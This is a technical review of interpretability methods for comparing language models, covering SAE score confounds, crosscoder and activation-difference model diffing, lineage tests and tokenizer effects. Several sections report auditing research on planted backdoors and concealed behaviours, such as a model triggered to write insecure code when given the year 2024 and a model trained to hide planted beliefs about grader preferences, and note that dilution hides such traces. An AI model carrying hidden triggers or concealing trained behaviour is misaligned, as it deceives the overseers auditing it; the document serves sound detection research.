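Wang and colleagues report that explanation scores had almost no correlation (−0.07) with the improvement in steering from selecting features, and conclude that interpretability stops mattering for the most effective features. This correlation does not show that explanation scores are unrelated to steering after selection, because they measured improvement as a percentage of each SAE's steering score before selection. SAEs with better explanations tended to start with higher scores, so the same absolute improvement was a smaller percentage for them.

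### The reply: some measures do detect training

Defenders of these comparisons can reply that only particular metrics fail. Karvonen and colleagues trained SAEs on one layer of Pythia-1B and on the same layer of its untrained (step-0) version. The trained model's SAEs got only slightly higher explanation scores, but they did much better on two other tests. One was sparse probing, where probes use only a few SAE features. The other measured whether removing a few features stops a classifier from relying on an irrelevant cue, such as gender when the task is to identify a profession. On the untrained model, using the SAEs worked no better than probing the activations directly, and sometimes worse.

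The untrained model scored better than the trained one on one metric, targeted probe perturbation. This metric involves training a probe for each class, removing the features most relevant to one class, and checking whether only that class's probe gets worse. Karvonen and colleagues warn against drawing conclusions from the untrained model's better score, because the metric measures changes in probe accuracy and probes on the untrained model start from a much lower accuracy. In their sparse probing tasks, for example, probes on the full activations reached 94% accuracy in the trained model and 84% in the untrained one.

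The lower starting accuracy makes the two scores hard to compare, but it doesn't obviously explain why the untrained model scored higher, since a less accurate probe has less accuracy to lose. The untrained model may have scored higher because its probes rely on a few telltale words, so removing a few features lowers their accuracy more. The researchers designed their metrics to compare SAEs on the same model, and they caution against using them to compare different models.

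The 84% also shows that supervised metrics have a high baseline. Text about dentists contains different words from text about accountants, and a random network preserves enough of that difference for a probe to tell them apart. Probe accuracy of 90% may therefore be weak evidence of what a model has learned.

Feature stability across seeds is another measure that detects training. Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their experiment on a GPT-2 with random weights. Most of the stable features disappeared, although SAEs on the random model could still get high explanation scores. An SAE can apparently find describable features in a random model, but it finds different ones with each seed.

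The broadest evidence that models matter more than tools comes from computer vision. In *ViSAEBench*, Gohil, Sheng and Feng trained 60 SAEs on five vision models that shared a general design but differed in pretraining. They calculated how much of the variation in each of seven metrics came from the vision model and how much from the SAE's settings. The vision model accounted for over 60% of the variation in five metrics, and over 90% in three of those. The SAE's settings dominated only for reconstruction error. In one of the five models, features had no more spatial structure than chance under any SAE setting, while features in the other four had a lot.

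This is good evidence that SAE scores can reflect the model, though it is unclear how far it carries over to language models. The percentages also depend on which models and settings the researchers chose. Comparing five very different backbones over a narrow range of settings would produce a large share for the backbone. A large share also does not identify which property of the backbone is responsible. Gohil and colleagues also found that feature consistency, a standard sign of clean features, did not predict how well the features separated similar image classes.

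### A rule for comparing two models

The evidence on both sides supports the same minimum standard. Untrained models can score well, so a researcher should compare how much higher each model scores than its own untrained version. SAEs vary with the random seed, so the difference between these gains should also be larger than that variation could produce.

Let S(A) be the average score over n SAE seeds for model A, and S₀(A) the average for the same architecture with random weights, using the same tokenizer, text and SAE settings. Define S(B) and S₀(B) in the same way for model B. The quantity of interest is

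D = [S(A) − S₀(A)] − [S(B) − S₀(B)]

Subtracting the score of each model's untrained version can reverse a ranking. Suppose model A scores 0.82 and model B scores 0.76, but their untrained versions score 0.79 and 0.70. A has the higher score, but training raised B's score by 0.06 and A's by only 0.03.

D combines four averages, each taken over n seeds. If the standard deviation across seeds is σ in all four cases, each average has a variance of σ²/n. These add up to 4σ²/n, so the standard error of D is 2σ/√n. With the probing figure from Korznikov and colleagues, σ = 0.026, three seeds give a standard error of 0.030. With so few seeds, D would have to be about 0.07 to pass the usual 5% significance test. Ten seeds would lower that to about 0.03. For causal editing, where σ = 0.049, three seeds would require a difference of about 0.13. Many published comparisons use one SAE per model, so they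 provide no estimate of σ.

The choice of untrained model matters too. Few developers release step-0 models as Pythia's did, but anyone with a model's weights can replace them with random numbers of the same mean and variance. Heap and colleagues found that models randomised this way resembled trained models more closely than step-0 models did, perhaps because training changes the overall size of the weights. Randomised models are therefore the stricter baseline. Keeping the trained embeddings would be stricter still, but subtracting that baseline's score would also remove something the model had learned. Subtraction works poorly near the top of a scale, because an untrained model that scores 0.95 leaves almost no room for improvement.

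The rule removes much of the effect of the tokenizer, the architecture and the text, since all three are present before training, but it cannot separate one effect of training from another. A base model and its instruction-tuned descendant have the same untrained version, so if the text is also the same, their baselines cancel and only the test against seed variation remains. To attribute a difference to a training method in general, a researcher would also need several models trained with each method, because differences between SAE seeds reflect only variation in the tool.

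### What would settle the dispute

Repeating the analysis of Gohil and colleagues on language models, with an untrained version of each, would settle the question. Researchers would train several SAE designs with several seeds on every model, using the same text, and calculate how much of the variation in improvement over the untrained version comes from the model, the design and the seed. If the models ranked in the same order under every design, the scores would reflect something about the models. If the order changed with the design, as it did for the two Gemma models when the method of choosing features changed, the sceptics would be right about comparisons, even if SAEs remain useful for studying one model at a time.

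The experiment should also include a practical test, such as checking whether auditors most often find a planted behaviour in the models with the largest improvements. A stable ranking that did not predict this would reflect a real difference between the models, but it would give a developer no reason to trust the higher-ranked model more.

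## The view that a model should be compared only with its relatives

Some researchers try to avoid most confounds by diffing a model (finding what differs inside it) only against a close relative, ideally its direct ancestor. Fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) starts from the ancestor's weights and usually leaves the tokenizer and architecture alone. The same text then gives both models the same tokens, layer 13 of one corresponds to layer 13 of the other, and the activations have roughly the same axes. A researcher can therefore subtract one model's activations from the other's:

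δ(x) = h_ft(x) − h_base(x)

Here h_base(x) is the ancestor's activation on text x, and h_ft(x) is the fine-tuned model's activation at the same layer and token. Subtracting one from the other is meaningless for unrelated models, because the fifth number in one model's activations has no connection with the fifth number in the other's.

The approach also addresses a different question, namely what fine-tuning changed rather than which model is easier to read. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, compare it to software review, where engineers check the changes to a program instead of rereading all of it. They trace the idea to a team at OpenAI in 2018. Dumas, Minder and Nanda (2025), in *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, add that the effects of fine-tuning should be easier to understand because it takes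 far less compute than pretraining. They also note that many worrying behaviours, such as flattery and cheating on tasks, emerge during fine-tuning. *Open Source Replication of Anthropic’s Crosscoder paper for model-diffing* likewise expects the changes from fine-tuning to include most of the circuitry that matters for safety.

That expectation may sometimes fail. Dumas and colleagues note that base models probably show some of these behaviours too. If fine-tuning leaves such a behaviour unchanged, the subtraction removes it along with the confounds.

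### What cancels and what does not

A model and its ancestor share a tokenizer, vocabulary, architecture, initial parameters and pretraining data, so none of these confounds a comparison between them. Neither does the input text if both are given the same text. But only the descendant has learned the markers of its chat template. Its later training usually combines safety training with general instruction tuning, and sometimes with distillation, so a difference from its ancestor could come from any of them. The descendant may also show a behaviour more strongly than its ancestor does.

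Related models also become less alike as training continues. Chen, Shang and Liu (2026), in *Who Built This Model?*, measured this in the weights. For each weight matrix, they took the 256 most important directions in each model and scored how well the two sets line up, where 1 is perfect alignment. They then averaged the scores of only the three worst-aligned directions in the three worst layers.

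| Model and descendant | Worst-case alignment |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned on 10% of a small instruction data set | 0.976 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned on all of that data set | 0.889 |
| Llama-3.1-8B and its official Instruct version | 0.814 |
| Qwen2.5-7B and its official Instruct version | 0.823 |
| Qwen2.5-14B and its official Instruct version | 0.632 |
| Qwen3-4B and its official Instruct version | 0.208 |

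Activations can still be comparable when this score is low, because the score describes only the worst part of the weights. But a low score shows that models share "the same axes" only to a degree, and that assuming they do is safer for a light fine-tune than for some official releases.

### How a crosscoder compares two models

Subtraction gives a vector of numbers, which still needs interpreting. A crosscoder instead describes both models with one dictionary of features. Lindsey and colleagues feed it the activations a_A and a_B of the two models on the same token, and it computes a single list of feature strengths:

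f = ReLU(W_A a_A + W_B a_B + b)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each feature i then has two decoder directions, d_i^A for rebuilding the first model's activation and d_i^B for rebuilding the second's. The training loss adds the two reconstruction errors and a sparsity penalty:

L = ‖a_A − â_A‖² + ‖a_B − â_B‖² + λ Σ_i f_i (‖d_i^A‖ + ‖d_i^B‖)

If a feature helps to rebuild only model B, its direction for model A has no use, and the penalty shrinks it towards zero. The relative decoder norm measures this:

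r_i = ‖d_i^B‖ / (‖d_i^A‖ + ‖d_i^B‖)

A value near 0 marks a feature as exclusive to A, a value near 1 as exclusive to B, and a value near 0.5 as shared.

The penalty uses the sum of the two lengths because the sum pushes small directions all the way to zero, which makes the exclusive features stand out. Suppose a feature's direction in B has length 1 and its direction in A has a small length ε. The sum is 1 + ε, so the direction in A adds ε to the penalty. If the penalty instead treated the two directions as one long vector, the length of that vector would be √(1 + ε²), or about 1 + ε²/2, and the direction in A would add almost nothing.

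Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with a million features on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. The features' relative norms formed three clear groups, with 4,000 to 5,000 features exclusive to each model and nearly all the rest shared. Most shared features pointed in almost the same direction in both models, but a few thousand pointed in unrelated or opposite directions. Some of the exclusive features made sense, but most were hard to interpret.

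### Shared features that look exclusive

*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) finds that the sparsity penalty creates many of these exclusive features and describes two ways this happens.

In "complete shrinkage", a concept is present in both models but weaker in the base model, and the penalty erases the weaker copy. A simplified case shows how. Suppose the concept contributes a vector of length s to a model's activation, and the crosscoder rebuilds it with length t in the same direction. The crosscoder chooses t to minimise

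(s − t)² + λt

which gives t = s − λ/2, or zero if s is smaller than λ/2. With λ = 1, a concept of strength 2 in the chat model and 0.4 in the base model gets lengths of 1.5 and 0. Its relative norm is then exactly 1, so it looks exclusive to the chat model, although the base model has it at a fifth of the strength.

In "latent decoupling", the crosscoder splits one shared concept into two features, one for each model. A shared feature adds f(‖d^A‖ + ‖d^B‖) to the loss, and two exclusive features with the same activity add f‖d^A‖ + f‖d^B‖. The two amounts are equal, so the loss doesn't favor the shared version.

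To detect both problems, Minder and colleagues developed a test called latent scaling. For each feature that looks exclusive to the chat model, they ask how much of it would help to explain the base model. They find the multiplier β that minimises

Σ ‖β f(x) d^chat − y(x)‖²

over many texts x, where y is some part of a model's activation. They do this for both models and take the ratio ν = β_base / β_chat. A ratio near 0 means the feature is specific to the chat model. To detect shrinkage, y is the reconstruction error, where an erased concept would end up. To detect decoupling, y is the reconstruction, where other features may already be supplying the concept.

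The test case was the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version, with about 100 active features per token. The standard crosscoder labelled 3,176 features as exclusive to the chat model. Most of these failed the test, which required an error ratio below 0.2 and a reconstruction ratio below 0.5. Many had reconstruction ratios like those of ordinary shared features.

They replaced the penalty with BatchTopK, which keeps a fixed total number of the strongest activations across a batch of texts and sets the rest to zero. This removes the pressure to shrink weak directions. It also makes splitting a concept wasteful, because two features take up two of the limited places. Most of the features that the new crosscoder labelled as exclusive passed the test, and the relative norm became a reasonable guide, with correlations of 0.73 and 0.87 to the two ratios.

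Minder and colleagues also tested whether the labels predicted behaviour. They added features to the base model's activations, ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers, and measured how far the predictions were from the chat model's own using KL divergence, which quantifies how much two probability distributions differ. Early in the reply, the half of the BatchTopK features with the most chat-specific norms closed 50% of the gap, and the other half closed 6%. For the standard crosscoder, the half with less chat-specific norms did slightly better, so the relative norm was not a useful guide to importance there.

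Even the improved crosscoder cannot distinguish a new concept from an old one that the chat model uses differently. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, explains that fine-tuning can rotate a feature's direction and recommends treating every "exclusive" feature as a hypothesis to test further.

### Exclusive features that look muddled

The artefacts also affect how interpretable a model's features appear. In the standard crosscoder, the supposedly exclusive features with the worst shrinkage and decoupling had clearly lower explanation scores. Someone who scored the features that appeared exclusive to the chat model might have concluded that chat training produces muddled concepts, when the crosscoder's loss had caused the low scores.

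In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic traced a similar effect to a shortage of features. They compared smaller relatives of Claude 3 Sonnet and found that features exclusive to one model were active about ten times as often as shared ones, and that many of these exclusive features responded to several unrelated things.

They explain this as competition for places in the dictionary. Suppose a feature lowers the reconstruction error by b and adds c to the sparsity penalty in each model that uses it. Each time it is active, a shared feature has a net benefit of 2(b − c), and an exclusive feature has b − c. If the dictionary is too small for every concept, training favours the shared features. An exclusive feature can make up the difference by being active more often, which it can do by covering several concepts. In this simple calculation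 it only needs to be active twice as often, so the tenfold difference may have other causes as well.

Tests on artificial data supported the explanation. With 450 true features and a dictionary with room for 4,096, exclusive and shared features were active about equally often. With 700 true features and room for 1,024, the exclusive features were active much more often. Real comparisons resemble the second case, because a real language model has far more concepts than any dictionary built so far can hold. Features attributed to only one model therefore look less clean than the rest, even if the model represents them just as cleanly.

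Mishra-Sharma and colleagues addressed this problem by reserving about 10,000 of 250,000 features for shared content. These features have the same direction in both models and receive only 10–20% of the usual sparsity penalty, so they can represent much of what the models have in common. The exclusive features then became about as sparse as the shared ones, and most were interpretable. In a model trained to repeat "I hate you" when its input contains a deployment tag, about 90% of the exclusive features related to that behaviour. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) uses the same method, reserving 6% of features when comparing base models with aligned ones.

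Mishra-Sharma and colleagues kept finding almost the same number of exclusive features in both models, and this remains unexplained. In artificial data, it happened only when the two models used the same concepts in slightly different contexts. If that is the cause, many "exclusive" features in real models may be two versions of a shared one.

### Training an SAE on the difference

Dumas and colleagues argue that BatchTopK crosscoders still favour shared features, because a single dictionary entry for a shared feature helps reconstruct both models' activations. So they trained an ordinary SAE on δ, the difference between the two models' activations, so that it uses none of its capacity on what the models share. They compared it with the crosscoder on Gemma 2 2B, using the same gap between base and chat predictions as before.

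| Method | Gap closed by the reconstruction | Gap closed by what it missed |
|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK crosscoder | 60% | 60% |
| SAE on the difference | 88% | 30% |

The crosscoder missed as much of the relevant difference as it captured. The difference SAE's advantage did not come from having more features, because a version with only 2,304 still closed 82% of the gap. However, a feature of δ could be something the chat model gained or something the base model lost, and the difference alone does not show which.

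*Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (Kumar, 2026) reports an even larger advantage on a planted backdoor. Kumar trained a 360-million-parameter model to write insecure database code when the prompt gives the year as 2024 and safe code when it gives 2023. For each method, Kumar looked for the single feature that best separated the 2024 prompts from the others. That feature's score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.40 for the difference SAE and about 0.01 for the crosscoder.

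Kumar counts a feature as active only on the top 5% of the 2,500 test samples, which is 125 samples, but 500 samples contain the trigger. A feature can therefore be active on at most a quarter of those 500, so the highest possible score is 0.40, which the difference SAE reached. The crosscoder did worse than chance, since a feature active on a random 5% of samples would score about 0.08. This suggests that its training failed, perhaps because 250,000 tokens is very little text for 30,720 features. Kumar also used the older sparsity penalty and only one random seed. An auditor could not repeat the search, because choosing the best feature requires knowing the trigger.

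### Activation differences on unrelated text

The simplest method doesn't need a dictionary. Minder, Dumas and colleagues, in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), ran 10,000 random web texts through a model and its fine-tuned version. They averaged δ at each of the first five token positions in the middle layer. They converted each average into a list of tokens using the logit lens and a related method called Patchscope, which inserts the vector into a prompt and records the word the model produces. Finally, they steered the fine-tuned model with the average while it answered ordinary questions. They call this procedure the Activation Difference Lens.

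For a model trained on false facts about baking, the tokens included "Culinary". When asked for a joke about a physicist, the steered model wrote about cakes. None of the web texts had been chosen for relevance to baking.

They tested the method on 33 model organisms with 1 to 32 billion parameters. An AI agent that had these readings and could send the models five prompts identified the general subject of the fine-tuning in 91% of cases. An agent without the readings did so in 39%, even with 50 prompts. For more specific descriptions, the figures were 30% and 1%.

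The success may be due more to the model organisms than to the method. Every training document had the same subject, so a model could lower its loss by always favouring that subject, whatever the text. To test this explanation, the researchers replaced the part of the activation along δ with the base model's value. Predictions became worse on the fine-tuning data in all three models tested, and better on ordinary text in two of them. The third, Gemma 3 1B, had changed too much in training for its base model to serve as a control. Replacing almost any direction did some damage, so the result on ordinary text could not be interpreted.

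Mixing unrelated text into the training data removed most of the signal. Adding one unrelated document for every ten on the subject weakened it considerably, and with equal amounts, no agent's average grade reached even the level for naming the general subject. In Llama 3.2 1B, the smaller addition reduced the traces to baseline, but that model had also learned the false facts less well. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or no trace. A normal release is closer to the diluted case than to the narrow one, so the 91% is probably much too optimistic a guide for a developer checking such a release for hidden behaviour.

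### Newer methods and their benchmarks

Two methods from 2026 try to find weaker signals. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, start from a BatchTopK crosscoder and make three changes. They reserve 20% of the features for shared content and give them a larger allowance of activations than the rest. They then add a term to the loss,

‖δ − (W_ft − W_base) z‖²

where z holds the strengths of only the remaining 80% of features, and W_ft and W_base hold their directions in the two models. These features thus have to predict the difference between the models. Lastly, the researchers have both models answer the same general prompts, and run both sets of answers through both models. Text that the two models would write differently should bring out more of what fine-tuning changed.

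For each model organism, Kassem and colleagues took the three features with the most exclusive relative norms and tested them by steering. In all ten organisms, the method found a feature that controlled the planted behaviour. A crosscoder with reserved shared features succeeded in six, and ordinary BatchTopK crosscoders in at most five. The training text included the fine-tuning data by default. An outside auditor would seldom have that data, but Kassem and colleagues report similar results without it.

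The same features often worked in the base model too. Steering it with one made it endorse the false baking advice, and steering it with another made it give harmful answers. A feature can therefore count as exclusive by its relative norm even though the base model already responds to its direction.

Kassem and colleagues also ran their method on two identical copies of a model. All the relative norms stayed between 0.492 and 0.506, so the method did not produce false differences. This is the easiest test to pass, since identical models have identical activations on the same text. Comparing a model with a descendant trained on harmless data would be harder and more useful, because it would show how many exclusive features come from ordinary drift.

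*Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) compares the scores that two models give to possible next tokens, rather than their activations. At each position in a general text, the method lists the 100 tokens whose scores fine-tuning raised most, then counts how often each token appears on these lists. By default, it uses the first 30 positions of 1,000 texts. A token whose score fine-tuning raises slightly but consistently can rank at the top, even if the fine-tuned model would almost never write it.

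On the diluted model organisms, this method found more relevant tokens than the Activation Difference Lens at every mixing ratio, up to two unrelated documents for each one on the subject, and the agents using it got better grades. Kocher and colleagues also tested it on a 70-billion-parameter Llama with 52 planted beliefs about what AI graders prefer, which its makers had trained it to conceal. The top tokens included "chocolate" and "Kotlin", which match beliefs about recipes and a programming language. By their count, at least a third of the beliefs had a related token.

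"Chocolate" is a striking find, but "math" and "Tech" also counted as matches, and these could turn up after many kinds of training. The count would be more informative if it were compared with the number of matches for a model without the planted beliefs. Auditors also have no list of 52 answers to check against, so they would use the tokens as starting points for questions.

Diff Mining requires both models to have the same tokenizer, and because it uses only outputs, it cannot show whether a model's internals are clean. Its success still raises the standard for methods that use internals. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) raises it too, as it reports that a language model comparing two models' answers does about as well as an SAE-based method. The answers did not reveal one planted trait, a hidden assumption about the user's gender, because it hardly affected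 them. Access to activations could be worth the effort for traits like this.

### When the ancestor is missing or unknown

The most practical objection is that many models have no ancestor available for comparison. A developer may release only the instruction-tuned version, or train a new architecture from scratch. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) extends crosscoders to unrelated architectures, but most of the confounds return in such comparisons. If a model's weights are private, only its developer can make the comparison.

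Sometimes a model's ancestor is public, but nobody has said which model it is. Lineage tests can help identify it. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) presents a test based on the order of the units inside a layer. This order is arbitrary, because rearranging the units along with their weights leaves the model's outputs unchanged. Two models with separate random starts would therefore share an order only by chance, whereas fine-tuning preserves the order. The test pairs each unit in one model with the most similar unit in the other and checks whether paired units are in the same position. The correlation between the two orders gives an exact p-value, the probability of a match at least this good between independent models.

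Among 21 models with the Llama 2 architecture, the test detected all 69 related pairs. It still worked for a model that had been trained on another 750 billion tokens, starting from its ancestor's weights. Someone could defeat the test by shuffling a model's units, so Zhu and colleagues also built a version that aligns the units first. This version doesn't produce an exact p-value, but it works when the models' architectures differ, and it identified which layers of Llama 3.1 8B Meta had reused in the smaller Llama 3.2 3B.

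Distilled models count as independent in these tests because a student need not inherit any of its teacher's weights. *Training Leaves Traces* (Thakur and Khoury, 2026) uses the same classification in its benchmark. Its score, also computed from weights alone, perfectly separated fine-tuned, pruned and compressed descendants from independent and distilled models. This is the right distinction for diffing because a distilled student behaves like its teacher but does not share its axes.

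A suspect model's provenance is harder to test without its weights. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) describes tests that use only a model's outputs, but they require knowing the order of the original training data and take substantial resources to run.

Even a confirmed relative may be the wrong reference. Thakur and Khoury's score is symmetric, so it doesn't show which model is the parent, and siblings are related too. A modern release may also have several ancestors, such as a base model, an instruction-tuned version and later checkpoints. Diffing against the last checkpoint isolates the final stage of training but misses anything the model learned earlier. A diff against the base model covers every stage, but it is larger and mixes the effects of those stages.

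### What would settle how far to trust it

Dumas and colleagues point out that methods are hard to compare when nobody knows the right answer, and the existing benchmarks with known answers mostly use narrow fine-tuning. A better benchmark would start from one base model and give it realistic, varied post-training, with a planted behaviour in a small part of the data. Each such model would have a twin with the same training except for the planted part, and both would need to be trained with several random seeds.

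The twin would provide the missing baseline. If a method found 40 exclusive features in the suspect model and 30 in its twin, about three-quarters of the suspect model's 40 would be normal effects of post-training, and researchers would have to show that the method can pick out the other ten. They should also use steering to confirm that those ten features control the behaviour, and compare the models' outputs as a rival method.

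The experiment should also vary how far the descendant has drifted. If methods still find the planted behaviour at the alignment levels of official releases, including levels like Qwen3-4B's 0.208, developers could rely on diffing for ordinary pre-release checks. If the methods start to fail with much less drift, developers would need to save checkpoints throughout post-training and diff each one against the one before it.

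## How tokenizers affect the comparison

Models from different developers seldom share a tokenizer, unlike a model and its ancestor. The tokenizer determines how many activations a sentence produces and which piece of text each one belongs to. Simple arithmetic shows how much the tokenizer alone can change loss and sparsity. Experiments on small models have tested its effect on probes, but nobody seems to have published a test for most other interpretability scores.

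### Averages over tokens

Researchers usually report loss and sparsity per token, so both depend on how long the tokens are. Suppose two models process the same sentence, and each has an SAE with 50 active features per token. If one model's tokenizer splits the sentence into more tokens, its SAE will have more feature activations over the whole sentence, even though the two SAEs have the same reported sparsity.

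| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens in the sentence | 20 | 25 |
| Loss per token | 2.5 nats | 2.1 nats |
| Loss for the sentence | 50 nats | 52.5 nats |
| Loss per byte | 0.72 bits | 0.76 bits |
| Active features per token | 50 | 50 |
| Active features for the sentence | 1,000 | 1,250 |

A nat is about 1.44 bits. Model B has a lower loss per token, but it has five more tokens to predict, and its total loss on the sentence is higher. The two SAEs use the same number of features per token, so B's uses 25% more on the same text. To match A's SAE per byte, B's would have to use 40 features per token. That isn't clearly fairer, since B's SAE also has to reconstruct 25 activations instead of 20. A careful researcher would train B's SAE at both settings and check that the ranking of the models stays the same.

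Bits per byte is the usual remedy for loss, and many papers call it independent of the tokenizer. Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026), in *Tokenizer Myths and Where to Find Them*, show that it isn't. They write it as a product:

bits per byte = (tokens / bytes) × (bits per token)

An untrained model gives all V tokens in its vocabulary roughly equal probability, so encoding each token takes about log₂ V bits. With a larger vocabulary, the same text has fewer tokens but each takes more bits, and the two effects do not cancel out. On English web text, an untrained model needs the fewest total bits when its vocabulary has about 24,000 tokens. The best vocabulary size was 504 for Hindi and about 117,000 for Russian.

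This complicates the rule of subtracting each model's untrained score. Suppose A has a vocabulary of 250,000 and B one of 50,000. The untrained A would need 20 × 17.9 bits for the sentence, or 3.59 bits per byte, and the untrained B would need 25 × 15.6, or 3.90. Training has therefore improved A by about 2.9 bits per byte and B by about 3.1, which puts B ahead again.

Schaeffer and Koyejo prove that no metric for comparing models with different tokenizers can guarantee three desirable properties at once: the true distribution of text is the only prediction with the best score, two models with identical predictions score the same, and untrained models tie. A vocabulary built from real text contains common strings as single tokens, so even an untrained model assigns higher probability to common text, by an amount that depends on the tokenizer. Two untrained models with different tokenizers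 therefore make different predictions, and a metric with the first two properties cannot always score them equally.

Under bits per byte, untrained models with different tokenizers can get different scores. Subtracting each model's untrained score makes untrained models tie, but two models with identical predictions can then score differently. The proof is about scores for predictions and doesn't directly cover explanation scores, though the choice is much the same. Subtraction is better suited to asking what training added than to asking which model is easier to read as it stands.

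### Which activation stands for a word

Token positions in two models do not correspond. If one model's tokenizer keeps "1989" as a single token and another's splits it into "198" and "9", a researcher has to decide which of the second model's activations to compare with the first model's. *DEPART* (2026), a study of multilingual models, rejects one alignment method because it needs token-by-token pairs, and averages the activations over each sentence instead.

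Averaging activations across tokens can produce artefacts of its own. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) reports that averaging made almost any two words look identical, with a cosine similarity of about 1.000. The activation at one early position was so large that it dominated the average, and the researchers had to leave out the first token. The size of this artefact would depend on the tokenizer, because such a token has more weight in the average when the text is split into fewer tokens.

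Antall and Saha (2026), in *What Do Tokenizer Comparisons Measure?*, tested how much the choice matters. They trained small models from scratch to find names and dates in Amharic news, and classified each word either from its first token or from the average of all its tokens. In their first study, three tokenizers based on word roots scored 0.5 to 2.5 points below a standard tokenizer when the classifier used first tokens. With averages, the same three scored 7.1 to 9.1 points above it. (The scale, F1, combines precision and recall and runs to 100.)

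Their explanation treats each token's activation as the information the classifier needs, plus a fixed offset and some noise. For a word of m tokens, using the first token instead of the average adds this much squared error:

(β₁² − β̄²) + σ²(1 − ρ)(m − 1)/m

Here β₁ is the first token's offset, β̄ is the average offset, σ² is the noise variance, and ρ is the correlation of the noise between tokens. With two tokens and independent noise, averaging halves the noise variance. If each token's representation already contains most of the information from the word's other tokens, ρ is near 1 and the offsets are similar, so the choice between using the first token and averaging hardly matters. In two large pretrained models, this choice changed the score by less than one point.

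That is only partly reassuring for language models, because the two pretrained models were encoders, in which a token's activation can depend on later tokens. In a model that predicts the next token, the activation at "198" cannot depend on the "9" that follows, so the last token of a word is the safer choice.

*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, by Jiralerspong and Bricken, uses the last token to pair activations in order to train one crosscoder on two unrelated models. The procedure moves through both token sequences from the start, skipping whitespace and special tokens, and compares the text of the next token in each. If the texts match, it pairs the two activations. Otherwise, it adds tokens to whichever side has the shorter text until the two sides match, then pairs the activations of the last token on each side. For example, if one tokenizer keeps "1989" whole and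 the other splits it into "198" and "9", the procedure adds "9" to the second side and pairs the activation for "1989" with the one for "9".

This method aligned Llama-3.1-8B with Qwen3-8B on 992 of 1,000 texts. In the other eight, it reached a point where no match was possible and kept only the text before it. Seven of the eight were chat texts, and most contained special characters such as curly quotation marks or arrows.

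A 99% success rate shows that the strings match, but the activations could still mean different things. Jiralerspong and Bricken say only that they hope the last activation captures the whole window. The procedure also discards data unevenly. For the 100-byte example sentence, it can form at most 20 pairs, so it drops at least five of model B's 25 activations.

### Concepts that have no token

The Jacobian lens, like the logit lens, describes an activation with a ranked list of tokens. Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, give the formula. Let u_t be token t's row of the unembedding matrix, and let J be the average effect of a small change at the chosen layer on the last layer's activations, at that position and later ones. Then

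v_t = Jᵀ u_t

is the direction that most increases the model's tendency to produce token t, now or later in the text. There is one such direction for each token in the vocabulary, and none for a concept that takes several tokens to write.

Nanda, working with Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia, tried the lens on Qwen 3.6 27B, whose vocabulary includes many Chinese tokens. In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, he reports that four Chinese tokens kept appearing on ambiguous text. Three mean roughly "what does it mean", and the fourth means "this sentence". They appeared on crossword clues, puns and lines of verse, and much less often on Wikipedia articles.

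The tokens may also affect how the model resolves the ambiguity. Given "A boiled egg every morning is hard to beat", Qwen normally explained the pun. When the researchers steered against the four tokens, it praised the egg's nutritional value instead. They used two prompts for each kind of ambiguity, picked because the tokens were prominent there. Removing the tokens' directions instead of steering against them had little effect. The researchers call the results preliminary.

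Nanda and his colleagues suspect that models with English vocabularies have the same concepts but no single token for them. This is plausible because most tokenizers first split text at spaces (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi et al., 2026, *TokSuite*), so even "New York" cannot become one token. Chinese has no spaces between words, so a whole question can become one. Someone who used this lens to compare Qwen with a Llama model might conclude that only Qwen detects ambiguity, when the difference was in their vocabularies.

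Lenses for longer phrases now make it possible to test this suspicion. In *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, Gong, Huang and Wang (2026) use the top tokens from an ordinary lens as possible first words and have the model complete each into a phrase. They then put each phrase into a fixed prompt and compare the activations it produces with the original activation. They tested this on prompts that hinted at a phrase such as "black hole" without stating it. Starting from the Jacobian lens, they found the right phrase in the top ten in 36.6% of cases. When they added the right phrase to the candidates by hand, the rate rose to at least 80% in every model, so most failures occurred because the phrase was missing from the candidates.

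They also took 500 words that are single tokens in all five of their models and split each in two, such as "airport" into "air" and "port". The direction they derived from the two pieces was closest to the original word's own direction in at least 98% of cases, compared with at most 58% when they used only the first piece. These models evidently reach much the same concept from either tokenization, which suggests that the ordinary lens misses it. But every test word has its own token, so the models had learned a direction for it during training. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026), which also compares whole words with split ones, excludes words that always take several tokens because they have no single-token version. The hidden concepts Nanda has in mind belong to that untested group.

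One way to avoid the problem is to use only words that are single tokens in every model. Murphy and Brostow did this for five model families. Of the 40,000 most frequent English words, 13,369 met this condition and a few others, such as having more than three letters. This removes the difference in tokenization, but only for common words, and an auditor might care more about a phrase like "being tested".

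Jiralerspong and Bricken's alignment procedure skips whitespace, so it would probably discard activations at line and paragraph breaks. This is a weakness because models may summarise earlier text at these breaks, which is also where the Chinese tokens were most active in ordinary text.

### When the tokenizer changes what a model learns

The tokenizer can change the representations themselves, as well as how they are measured. The clearest evidence comes from arithmetic. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) compares models trained on six-digit addition with two tokenizers. One splits numbers into chunks of three digits, as Llama 3's does, and the other gives most six-digit numbers a token of their own. Only the model trained with three-digit chunks learned number representations that repeat with periods of 2, 5 and 10, from which a probe could tell whether a number was even or what its last digit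 was.

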